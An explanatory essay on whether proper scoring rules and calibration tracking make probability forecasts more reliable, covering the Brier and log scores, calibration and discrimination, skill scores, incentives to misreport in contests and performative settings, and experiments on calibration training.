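# Do proper scoring rules and calibration tracking make forecasts more reliable?

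## What do scoring rules and calibration measure?

A probability forecast states the chance, from 0 to 1, that a defined event will happen by a defined date. Scoring rules and calibration tracking are the two standard ways to check such forecasts against what happened. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. Calibration tracking compares the probabilities a forecaster has stated over many questions with how often the events happened. Weather forecasters used both early on. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers developed scoring rules into a general approach during the 1970s, with applications in meteorology, economics and psychology.

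Both methods need numerical probabilities, which many predictions lack. In March 1951 a US National Intelligence Estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board behind the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official later asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had in mind when they agreed to the wording, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%. No outcome could have shown the estimate wrong, because it made no definite claim. A survey that Wark reports in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on what "probable" means but much disagreement about other expressions.

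Even a numerical forecast can't be refuted by a single outcome unless it is exactly 0% or 100%. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecaster may not have made a mistake, since three in ten such events should fail to happen. If it does happen, that doesn't show 70% was right, because a 95% forecast would have fit that outcome too. There is also no true probability to look up afterwards. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) makes this point about medical risk, where each patient is unique and a doctor sees only whether the event occurred. Probabilities therefore have to be checked in batches. Each question in the batch also needs a resolution, which is a ruling, by criteria fixed in advance, on whether the event happened.

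### The Brier score and the log score

Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters had long complained that verification schemes tempted them to play the system instead of studying the weather. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that he thought would remove the temptation. In its modern form for yes-or-no events it is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, averaged over questions:

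Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability stated for question i, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his original scores run from 0 to 2 and are double those used today.

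The main alternative is the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = ln(p) if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Higher is better, and the best possible score is 0. A forecast of 70% scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it does not. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the score back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952.

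The Brier and log scores differ most in how heavily they penalize confident errors. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 90% chance gets a Brier score of 0.81, and one who gave it 99% gets 0.98, which is not much worse. Their log scores are −2.3 and −4.6. A forecaster who gave it 100% gets a log score of minus infinity, and their average stays there however well they forecast later.

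The choice of scoring rule can change how forecasters rank. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers took ten people who had all forecast the same 21 world events on a public website and ranked them by Brier score and by log score. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15. The person who came third on the Brier score came last on the log score, having made extreme forecasts, some of which turned out wrong. This is good evidence that the choice of rule can matter, but with only ten people, it is weak evidence of how much it usually does. Earlier researchers whom Merkle and Steyvers cite mostly found that the popular rules produce similar rankings.

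### Why an honest report gets the best expected score

What the Brier and log scores have in common is that both are proper: a forecaster who wants the best expected score can do no better than to report what they believe. A rule is strictly proper if every other report does worse. For the Brier score the proof takes a few lines. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports p. By the forecaster's own lights, there is a chance q of scoring (1 − p)² and a chance 1 − q of scoring p². The expected score is therefore

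q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change the last term, q(1 − q). The term (p − q)² is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise, so the honest report is the unique best one. The honest report is also the unique best one under the log score. The expected log score is q ln(p) + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and its slope in p, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is positive when p is below q, zero when p equals q and negative when p is above q.

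A scoring rule can easily fail to be proper by accident. Perhaps the most natural score is the distance between forecast and outcome, |p − x|, and it is not proper. If the forecaster believes the event has probability q, the expected distance is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + p(1 − 2q), which is a straight line in p. The line slopes down if q is above one half, so the expected distance is smallest at p = 1. It slopes up if q is below one half, so the expected distance is smallest at p = 0. A forecaster who believes 70% expects an error of 0.42 from reporting 70% and only 0.30 from reporting 100%. Even a forecaster who believes 51% does best by reporting 100%. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, call any report that departs from belief hedging, and under absolute error, hedging to 0 or 1 always lowers the expected error unless the belief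 is exactly one half.

The proof concerns only the forecaster's belief, q. Jolliffe and Stephenson warn that calling q the true probability is misleading, since two forecasters can hold different values of q for the same event. A badly informed forecaster therefore gets the best expected score, by their own estimate, by faithfully reporting a badly informed belief. The proof also assumes that the forecaster cares only about the expected score. The penalty for a small departure from q is slight. As Hoessly notes, a report that is off by ε adds ε² to the expected Brier score, so shading a forecast by ten percentage points adds only 0.01.

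### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a forecaster is well calibrated, events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster can be good at one but not the other. Meteorologists call discrimination "resolution", a word forecasters also use for the ruling on a question.

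Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. Forecaster A says 30% every day. Forecaster B says 80% on 30 of the days, of which 21 turn out wet, and 10% on the other 70, of which 9 turn out wet. A is perfectly calibrated, because it rained on 30% of the days that A put at 30%. B's calibration is slightly off, because it rained on 70% of the days that B put at 80% and on about 13% of the days that B put at 10%. But B has a much better Brier score, 0.145 compared with A's 0.21, where lower is better.

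- For A, 30 wet days cost 0.49 each and 70 dry days cost 0.09 each, a total of 21.0 and an average of 0.210.
- For B, the 80% days cost 21 × 0.04 + 9 × 0.64 = 6.6 and the 10% days cost 9 × 0.81 + 61 × 0.01 = 7.9, a total of 14.5 and an average of 0.145.

The log score agrees, at −0.46 for B against −0.61 for A.

A formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 shows where B's advantage comes from. Sort the forecasts into groups by the probability stated. In group k, let nₖ be the number of forecasts, pₖ the stated probability and oₖ the share of events that happened, and let o be the share over all N questions, known as the base rate. Then the Brier score equals

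Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o)

The first sum is the calibration error. The second is discrimination, which has a minus sign because it lowers the score. The final term is the uncertainty in the base rate, which is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

| | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
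| Forecaster B | 0.004 | 0.069 | 0.210 | 0.145 |

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a simpler way to understand the terms. If we replace each of B's forecasts with the frequency that followed it, so that 80% becomes 70% and 10% becomes 13%, B's score falls from 0.145 to 0.141. That small drop is B's calibration error. B's discrimination is the difference between 0.141 and 0.210, the score of a forecaster who knows only the base rate. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that every proper score splits into calibration and discrimination in this way.

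So calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. A builder who needs a dry day to pour concrete can't use A's forecast to choose one, because it is the same every day, and will get rain 30% of the time. Working only on days when B forecasts a 10% chance of rain cuts that to 13%. Brier wrote in 1950 that a good match between forecast and observed probabilities is "not sufficient" to show how useful the forecasts are, and that the most useful ones are generally close to 0% or 100%. A forecaster can even produce good calibration artificially.

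Calibration is still useful in itself because users can take the numbers at face value. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) prove a version of this in *U-Calibration*. Over a long enough run, people who act on well-calibrated forecasts will do about as well as if they had known the base rate and acted on that, or better, whatever their stakes. Forecasts tuned to do well on one scoring rule, such as the Brier score, don't guarantee this for every user.

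Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistical correction can always restore calibration in principle, but it can't add discrimination. If events that a forecaster gives an 80% chance consistently happen 70% of the time, a reader can lower the 80% to 70%. But if A never distinguished wet days from dry days, a reader can't recover that distinction from A's forecasts.

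Calibration is still worth measuring alongside discrimination. Machine-learning researchers often compare models by how well they rank cases, which ignores calibration. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) describes a comparison in which one model ranked cases slightly worse than its rivals but was much better calibrated, which the ranking measure could not show. A proper score combines discrimination and calibration in one number, so a good score can hide a fault in either. B, for example, had the better score but the worse calibration.

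All these terms are estimates from a limited number of days. A forecaster whose 80% forecasts were exactly right would expect 24 wet days out of 30, but would see 21 or fewer about one time in eight if the days were independent. B's calibration error may therefore be due to luck alone. The estimates are even less reliable for forecasters who use many different numbers, such as 62% and 67%, because each group then holds only a few forecasts. The usual remedy is to pool nearby values, such as everything from 60% to 70%, but Siegert notes that Murphy's three terms then no longer add up exactly to the score.

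### Baselines, skill and out-of-sample records

A Brier score depends on how hard the questions are as well as on the forecaster, so a score of 0.145 can't be judged good or bad on its own. Hoessly shows that if the true chance of an event rises from 10% to 20%, the expected score of a forecaster who knows the true chance gets worse by 0.07. Being wrong by ten percentage points on the original questions worsens the expected score by only 0.01. In Hoessly's simulations, forecasts that overstated every risk by about ten points scored 0.064 on cases where most true risks were close to 0 or 1. Perfect forecasts scored worse, at 0.167, on cases where the risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of questions.

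Luck also makes forecasters harder to compare. In 95% of Hoessly's simulations with evenly spread risks and 300 cases, the perfect forecaster scored between 0.144 and 0.190. The range for forecasts with random errors of up to twenty points was 0.156 to 0.203. If the two forecasters answered separate sets of 300 questions, the worse one would quite often get the better score. If they answer the same questions, much of the luck cancels out.

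The usual way to allow for difficulty is to compare a forecaster with a baseline, some simple forecast that takes no special insight. The skill score expresses the result as a fraction:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

The skill score is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts as good as the baseline and negative for worse ones. With A's constant 30% as the baseline, B's skill is 1 − 0.145/0.210, or 0.31. The score depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Against a baseline of always forecasting 50%, A has a skill of 0.16, even though A gives the same forecast every day.

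Even the base rate can be too easy to beat. Siegert examined forecasts of average European summer temperature from 1983 to 2009, using a proper score for quantities that comes out in degrees. The forecasts scored 0.138. A baseline built from the record of all the summers scored 0.22, which gives the forecasts a skill of about 0.37. But European summers were getting warmer, and a baseline that started from the previous summer's temperature scored 0.18. Against that, the skill drops to about 0.23. For any series with a trend, a fair baseline is one that continues the trend. (Siegert fitted his baselines to the same 27 summers on which he scored them, so the figures illustrate the method and are not a careful verdict on the forecasts.)

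The base rate should also come from data other than the questions being scored. Jolliffe and Stephenson show that a baseline computed from the outcomes shifts with them, which makes the skill score improper, though the gain from hedging shrinks as the number of questions grows. Forecaster A also could not have known on the first morning that exactly 30 of the next 100 days would be wet. Brier made the same point about his own example, in which it rained on 3 days out of 10. A forecaster relying on past climate records might have said 20% every day, which would have scored 0.22 on today's scale instead of the 0.21 for saying 30%.

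A forecasting record should also be out-of-sample, meaning that the answers to its questions played no part in making or tuning the forecasting method. B's corrected forecasts, with 70% in place of 80%, scored 0.141, but they were tested on the same days that the correction came from. If the shortfall in wet days was luck, the correction will make B's forecasts worse next season. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* shows more generally that splitting a score into its parts on a single archive of forecasts gives too optimistic an estimate of what recalibration could achieve. A method with enough adjustable parts can fit any set of past outcomes closely, so the record should count only forecasts made after the adjusting stops, on questions that are still open at the time.

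### Four ways in which scoring could help

Prediction markets and peer review are other ways to hold a forecaster to account. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so anyone can read the price as a probability. In peer review, other specialists judge a piece of work, usually before it can be checked against outcomes.

The claim that scoring makes forecasts more reliable can mean at least four things, and the evidence for them comes from different sources. Gneiting and Raftery distinguish two of them: scoring can encourage a forecaster to be careful and honest, and it can rank competing forecasters.

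Scoring could make reports honest. Someone who privately thinks 60% may say 90% to get attention, or 50% to avoid blame. A proper score removes the incentive to misreport, at least for a forecaster who cares about the score. The proof of properness applies only to this one of the four effects. Honest reporting would not improve A's forecasts, because A may already be sincere about knowing only the base rate.

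It could also teach the forecaster. After finding that the 80% days were wet only 70% of the time, B might use lower numbers next season, which would improve calibration if the discrepancy wasn't due to chance. B might also look for a sign shared by the nine rainy days that got a forecast of 10%, and learn to discriminate better. Experiments can test whether people do either of these things.

Readers could use a record of scores to decide whom to trust, even if the forecasters never change how they forecast. After the 100 days, a reader with access to both forecasters would listen to B, and would benefit to the extent that B's lead reflects lasting skill rather than a lucky stretch.

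Finally, scores could improve how forecasts are combined. Someone with forecasts from fifty people might give more weight to those with better records, or might notice that the group's average has been too close to 50% on past questions and move new averages further from 50%. This can make the combined forecast more accurate even if none of the fifty has become more honest or learned anything. An experiment that compares scored people with unscored people therefore provides evidence about honesty and learning, but doesn't show whether past scores are useful for choosing or weighting forecasters.

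## Does a proper scoring rule get people to report what they believe?

The proof that honest reports get the best expected score assumes a forecaster who cares only about that score, is indifferent to risk and cannot affect the event. Few forecasters meet all three conditions. Some dislike gambles, some want to win a tournament or protect a career, and some advise people whose response to the forecast can affect the event. Any of them can have a reason to misreport, even under a proper score.

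### Risk aversion and payment in lottery tickets

Risk-averse forecasters shade their reports towards 50% to make their payment less uncertain. Suppose an organiser pays a forecaster $100 minus $100 times the squared error, so a report of 50% earns $75 whatever happens. A forecaster who believes 80% and says so gets $96 if the event happens and $36 if it doesn't, an expected $84. Reporting 74% changes the two payments to about $93 and $45. This lowers the expected payment by only 36 cents but shrinks the gap between the two payments from $60 to $48, a trade many people would accept. For someone who values money in proportion to its square root, a common way to model risk aversion, the best report is about 74%.

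Experimenters found reports bunched towards 50% and eventually attributed this to risk aversion, as Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson recount in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022). To remedy this, they paid forecasters in chances of winning a prize instead of in money. Under the binarized scoring rule, which Hossain and Okui introduced in *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013), the forecaster wins a fixed prize if the prediction error is smaller than a random number. With squared error and a random number between 0 and 1, a forecaster who says 80% has a 96% chance of the prize if the event happens and a 36% chance if it doesn't.

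| Report | Chance of prize if the event happens | Chance of prize if it does not | Overall chance for someone who believes 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Under Hossain and Okui's binarized scoring rule, a better score raises the chance of winning a fixed prize but not the size of the prize. People should want the highest chance of winning whatever their attitude to risk, so in theory that attitude no longer affects what they report. Early experiments, including Hossain and Okui's own, found that this rule drew more accurate reports than one that set the money paid according to squared error.

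Danz and colleagues tested whether the rule gets people to report what they believe. To know what their subjects believed, they asked about a probability they had already told them. In each of ten rounds, students at the University of Pittsburgh were told the probability, which varied from 20% to 80%, that a random draw would select a red urn rather than a blue one. They then reported how likely red was, for a chance at $8. (They also made further guesses after seeing balls from the chosen urn.) Anyone who understood the task and wanted the prize should have reported the probability they had been told.

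Each group of about 60 students was told that accurate reports would give them the best chance of winning. One group also saw the exact winning chances for any report they considered, much as in the table above. In that group, 41.5% of reports were false and 85% of students misreported at least once. In a group that saw no numbers, 21.7% of reports were false. The whole difference came from odds other than 50%, where 52.8% of reports were false with the numbers and 20.3% without. Of these two groups, only the one that saw the numbers tended to err towards 50%. In another group, which learned its winning chances only after each round, false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

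Risk aversion is a poor explanation, because the students' measured attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. The table suggests a better one. For someone who believes 80%, reporting 70% lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point and raises the chance in the bad case from 36% to 51%. People who find it hard to combine the two columns, or who want some protection in the bad case, will tend to report closer to 50%. The students seem to have included both kinds. When Danz and colleagues gave students a calculator that combined the columns, the pull towards 50% disappeared, though 32.5% of reports were still false. Some students explained afterwards that they had stuck to 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of winning. When another group chose directly among the pairs of chances, with no mention of beliefs, most did not choose the pair with the best overall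 chance.

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the centre. They ran no new experiment, so this checks only the analysis. Danz and colleagues also found the bias in beliefs that people had formed for themselves. In an online study with about 70 students in each group, participants competed in fours at adding numbers and then estimated their chance of having come first. Men put their chance 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well in the group that saw no payoff numbers, but the gap was 4 points, too small to distinguish from zero, in the group that saw them. A researcher using only the second group would have concluded that men and women were equally confident.

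The evidence favors keeping incentives while telling forecasters that honest reporting is in their interest, without showing them a payoff table. Danz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which proper rules drew better reports than improper ones, and improper rules drew better reports than no payment at all. A group given a verbal account of how the prize draw worked, but no numbers, misreported only 24.5% of the time. Withholding the table won't help with regular tournament forecasters, who will know the formula anyway.

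### Contests

Most organisers rank forecasters and reward the top rather than paying each one by score, partly because one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments. Ranking by a proper score is not itself proper, because forecasters can sometimes improve their chance of winning by reporting something other than what they believe. Suppose ten people forecast one event and the best Brier score wins. Nine report 70%, and the tenth also believes the probability is 70%. If the tenth reports 70%, all ten tie, and each has a one-in-ten chance of winning the tie-break. Reporting 80% beats the other nine whenever the event happens, so by the tenth forecaster's own estimate it wins 70% of the time. It also worsens their expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.22, but the prize depends only on rank.

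*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski et al., 2021) gives an example from Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, including an annual contest to predict the US college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told Kaggle that he had modelled the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Similar incentives exist in more important tournaments, such as the Good Judgment Project, a large geopolitical forecasting tournament that gave its top 2% by Brier score the title of superforecaster. Adding questions makes luck less important, but a middling forecaster among thousands still has little hope of reaching the top by reporting honestly. Making a few extreme forecasts and hoping they prove correct offers a better chance, so a leaderboard can reward gambling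 as well as good judgment.

No contest with a fixed formula for picking the winner can make honesty strictly better than every alternative. Witkowski and colleagues prove this by counting: there are infinitely many possible reports but only finitely many ways for the contest to end, so some different reports must lead to exactly the same results. Their solution is to draw the winner by lot, with better forecasters getting better odds. For a single event with n forecasters, each one's chance is

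chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

Here the score is 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better. Forecasters' own reports don't affect the others' average score, so they can improve their chance only by raising their own expected score, which is highest when they report what they believe. In the example, the tenth forecaster believes 70%, and reporting 70% gives a 10% chance. Reporting 80% gives a 10.5% chance if the event happens and 8.5% if it doesn't, which averages 9.9% given that belief.

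Those figures also show that the lottery barely separates good forecasters from bad ones. Even a perfect forecaster with nine rivals who scored as badly as possible would have only a 20% chance of winning. With n forecasters, nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, and averaging the odds over many questions doesn't raise that limit. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second version for independent questions, which holds a separate lottery on each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize slowly approaches 100%. If one of ten forecasters has a Brier score 0.05 better than the rest, then after 1,000 questions that forecaster can expect to have won about 105 lotteries and each rival about 99, while luck typically moves each count by 9 or 10. Few tournaments have anywhere near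 enough questions for the best forecaster to win reliably. The method also can't use the log score, which has no lower limit, and its guarantee of honesty fails if forecasters think the questions are related.

An organiser who can afford to pay everyone can take the easier option of paying each forecaster according to their own score. Exaggeration doesn't always harm the people who use the forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Lichtendahl and others (2013) in which a simple average is more accurate when the forecasts are exaggerated than when they are honest, but they add that better ways of combining forecasts can take advantage of honest reports.

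### Reputation

Many professional forecasters have no formal score. Clients and employers compare their forecasts with what happened and judge how much they know. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models how this affects a forecaster who wants to look well informed. Forecasters in the model predict a quantity, such as economic growth, rather than a probability.

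Forecasters who want to look accurate have an incentive to move their forecasts towards the common expectation. Suppose everyone expects growth of 2%, a forecaster's private analysis gives 4%, and the two deserve equal weight. The honest forecast is 3%, from which clients who expect honesty would infer that the private analysis gave 4%. But the forecaster thinks growth will probably be about 3%, so an analysis that gave 3% would look more impressive afterwards. To make clients infer that it did, the forecaster must announce 2.5%, the average of 2% and 3%.

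The trick works only while clients don't understand the forecaster's incentive. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that once they do, forecasts stop being biased but become vague, because the forecaster can't convey everything they know in any stable arrangement. In the simplest informative arrangement, the forecast reveals only whether the forecaster's private analysis came out above or below the common expectation.

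Competing for a prize has the opposite effect. If the closest of many forecasts wins, the same forecaster should announce about 3.2%. A small step away from the honest 3% hardly reduces the chance of being right, and fewer rivals share the prize further from the 2% everyone expects. Even without a contest, forecasters who privately know they are good have a reason to exaggerate, because well-informed people depart further from the common view.

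The evidence favours exaggeration over herding. Studies of stock analysts' earnings forecasts reviewed by Ottaviani and Sørensen found that when analysts depart from what public information suggests, they tend to go too far. It's harder to say why, because analysts who sincerely overrate their own research would produce the same pattern as analysts who exaggerate on purpose to win. The review also covers work by Keane and Runkle, who argued that the statistical tests are weaker than they look because forecasters' errors tend to be correlated.

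Ottaviani and Sørensen note that honest reporting becomes the best strategy again if clients commit in advance to judging forecasters by the size of their errors. Publishing scores achieves this, as long as clients look at the scores themselves and not at who came first. But scoring can't remove every other motive. *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines reputation and contests in one model and adds bias, which arises, for example, when an analyst gains from investments that clients make because of a forecast. The Brier score penalizes small departures from belief so lightly that even a modest gain of this kind can outweigh the penalty.

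### Forecasts that change the event

McCarthy explicitly assumed in a 1956 paper on scoring rules that the forecaster cannot influence the event. The proof that honest reporting gives the best expected score fails without this assumption. An honest forecaster's expected Brier score is q(1 − q), where q is the chance of the event, and the proof could ignore this term because the forecaster could not change q. The term is smallest when the event is nearly certain to happen or nearly certain not to, so a forecaster who can influence the event can improve their expected score by making the outcome more predictable.

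Some forecasts are self-fulfilling. A prediction of high inflation, for example, can lead people to spend sooner, which pushes prices up. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models this by letting the true chance move part of the way towards the forecaster's report. Suppose the chance starts at 60% and moves two-fifths of the way. An honest report of 60% leaves it there, with an expected Brier score of 0.24. Reporting 80% raises the true chance to 68% and improves the expected score to 0.232, even though the report is now further from the true chance. Chan proves that every strictly proper rule creates some incentive to misreport unless the chance starts at exactly 50%, 0 or 1. Fining forecasters caught misreporting reduces the distortion but doesn't eliminate it.

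Chan proposes dropping the score, paying a flat fee and relying on the fines alone, so that the forecaster is concerned only with avoiding a failed audit. This could work where investigators can obtain documents that show what a bank's economists believed. For most forecasts, though, nobody can establish afterwards what the right probability was, and Chan acknowledges assuming in the model that it is known.

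Other forecasts make themselves wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid wave exceeds 50%. In the paper's simplified case, distancing always prevents the wave, and without it the wave always comes. Any forecast above 50% then makes the true chance zero, and any other forecast makes it 100%, so no scoring rule can get a forecaster who understands this to report a chance they believe.

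Splitting the question solves that problem. The forecaster can say that a wave is certain without distancing and impossible with it, and both statements are correct whatever the government does. This works if the forecast affects the wave only through the government's decision, and nothing else influences both the decision and the wave. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures for several scenarios of future pollution.

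Yet Boeken and colleagues show that ordinary proper scores don't guarantee honest answers to the split question. Only the forecast for the path taken gets a score, and the forecaster can influence which path that is. Suppose a forecaster believes that a wave has a 50% chance with distancing and a 90% chance without. If they say so, the government imposes distancing and they expect a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. If they falsely claim that the chance with distancing is 95%, the government doesn't impose it, and they expect a score of 0.09 for their honest 90% forecast. The public is worse off, and the false claim goes untested because distancing never happens.

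Boeken and colleagues propose two fixes for forecasts that can change the outcome. When the forecast informs a known decision, the organiser can give the forecaster a stake in the better decision by paying according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker, plus a suitably scaled proper score. Alternatively, the organiser can score an estimate of the gap between the forecast and the event's chance after the forecast has had its effect, which removes the reward for making events predictable. This requires repeated outcomes or other evidence about the chance, because a single yes-or-no outcome isn't enough to estimate it. For a one-off event, it may be simpler to choose a question that resolves before anyone has time to react. Boeken and colleagues mention Covid forecasters who kept to short horizons for this reason.

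### Rewarding research

A forecaster can honestly report a belief that is only a guess. Their incentive to research the question further depends on how much their expected score would improve, and this varies between proper rules. If a forecaster believes an event has a 50% chance of happening, finding out for certain whether it will happen improves their expected Brier score by 0.25. If they believe the chance is 1%, the improvement is about 0.01, which is 25 times smaller. Under the log score, the improvements are 0.69 and 0.056, a ratio of only about 12. So if an organiser scales the two rules to give the same reward for settling a 50% question, the log score gives about twice as much reward for settling the 1% question.

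*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) compares proper rules by an "incentivization index", which measures how well they encourage precise forecasts, and looks for the best rule under different measures of error. The organiser can also change the size of the payments. Doubling them all keeps a rule proper and doubles the reward for research, but larger sums may make risk-averse forecasters more cautious.

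## Do people forecast better once they are scored?

When forecasters improve after being scored, it takes a careful experiment to find out what helped. Scoring gives them performance feedback, which is information about their own judgments, such as a Brier score or a calibration chart. They almost always get outcome feedback too, meaning they learn what happened, as when a forecaster gives rain an 80% chance and then sees a dry day. Many also receive instruction in probability or in the subject of the forecasts.

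### Early calibration training

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published one of the most intensive tests in 1980. As Stone and Opel (2000) describe it in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, people answered 200 general-knowledge questions in each of eleven sessions, choosing between two answers and stating the probability that their choice was right. After every session they received their Brier score, a calibration chart and a measure of their overconfidence, which is how far their average stated probability exceeded the share of answers they got right. They then discussed the results with the experimenter for five to ten minutes. Their calibration clearly improved, and most of the gain seems to have come from the first session.

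It makes sense that one session was enough. Over 200 questions, luck typically shifts the share of correct answers by about three percentage points, so a gap of ten or fifteen points between confidence and accuracy is hard to dismiss as luck. But a calibration chart doesn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and their ability to do so (discrimination) did not improve.

Benson and Önkal (1992) had people predict the winners of college football games and state how confident they were, in four weekly sessions. Those who received feedback on their calibration became better calibrated, mainly by becoming less overconfident. Those who received scores for their discrimination did not improve on any measure. Another group received only the results of the previous week's games. *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts* (Niu and Harvey, 2022)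 reports that this group became less overconfident, but its Brier scores and calibration got worse over the four weeks. Every group received some feedback, so the study can't show how people would have changed with practice alone.

Stone and Opel used one subject, art history, to compare performance feedback with instruction. Performance feedback reduced overconfidence and left discrimination unchanged. Instruction improved discrimination but increased overconfidence, apparently because people overestimated how much they had learned. A forecaster who wants to reduce overconfidence and improve discrimination therefore needs to study the subject as well as their own record.

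Calibration can also appear to improve when the questions get easier. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern known as the hard–easy effect. In a 1977 experiment, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff taught people to tell European handwriting from American. Trained people got 71% of the answers right, compared with 51% for untrained people, and were better calibrated. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff attributed the better calibration to the hard–easy effect, not to skill at judging confidence. Someone who tracks their own calibration could see the same improvement just by choosing easier questions.

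*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reviews Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1980 study and one by Stone and Opel, and concludes that the benefits of early training faded over time and carried over little to other tasks.

### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters are the usual example of what regular feedback can achieve. A 1977 study by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found them very well calibrated, and Moore and colleagues put their average Brier score for rain the next day at 0.13. They answer the same question every day and learn the result within a day or so, which gives them hundreds of chances a year to notice an error. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) lists racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players as other well-calibrated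 groups. Both also get prompt feedback.

The record shows that people can be well calibrated under these conditions, but it doesn't show that feedback made them so, because there is no comparable group of forecasters who worked without it. Weather services may hire people who are good with probabilities, and those who are bad with them may leave. Weather forecasters also have physical theory, plentiful data and computer models, which people betting on an election or a war lack. Following the same forecasters from their first week would show whether they improved, but it wouldn't separate the effect of scores from the effect of seeing outcomes, because forecasters can see whether it rained even if nobody scores them.

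Comparing professions doesn't settle the question either. Intelligence analysts seldom get timely feedback, but Kelly and Mandel cite an analysis of more than 2,000 intelligence forecasts that found underconfidence, rather than the overconfidence one might expect. Related work found the most underconfidence where analysts probably faced the most pressure to answer for their judgments. Analysts may be understating their confidence to avoid blame, which would be more a problem of honest reporting than of learning.

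### Practice with an instant score

If one good session of feedback can correct overconfidence, an app should be able to provide it cheaply. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) describes the scoring used in one such program, Calibrate Your Judgment, which Greenberg's organisation ClearerThinking.org built with the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker. Users answer trivia and other questions, state their confidence and immediately receive points.

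Greenberg found in user tests that standard scores confuse people. Under the usual log score, even a good forecast earns a negative number. Under another common rule, the quadratic score, a user can gain points for a wrong answer. He wanted right answers to earn points, wrong answers to lose them and a pure guess to score zero. His Practical scoring rule achieves this by shifting and stretching a proper score. For a question with two possible answers, where p is the stated probability of being right, his version based on the log score is

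points if right = 10 × ln(p/0.5) ÷ ln(0.99/0.5)

points if wrong = 10 × ln((1 − p)/0.5) ÷ ln(0.99/0.5)

Users can choose any confidence from 50% to 99%. The 99% limit prevents infinite losses and sets the highest possible score at 10.

| Stated confidence | Points if right | Points if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 2.7 | −3.3 |
| 70% | 4.9 | −7.5 |
| 80% | 6.9 | −13.4 |
| 90% | 8.6 | −23.6 |
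| 99% | 10 | −57.3 |

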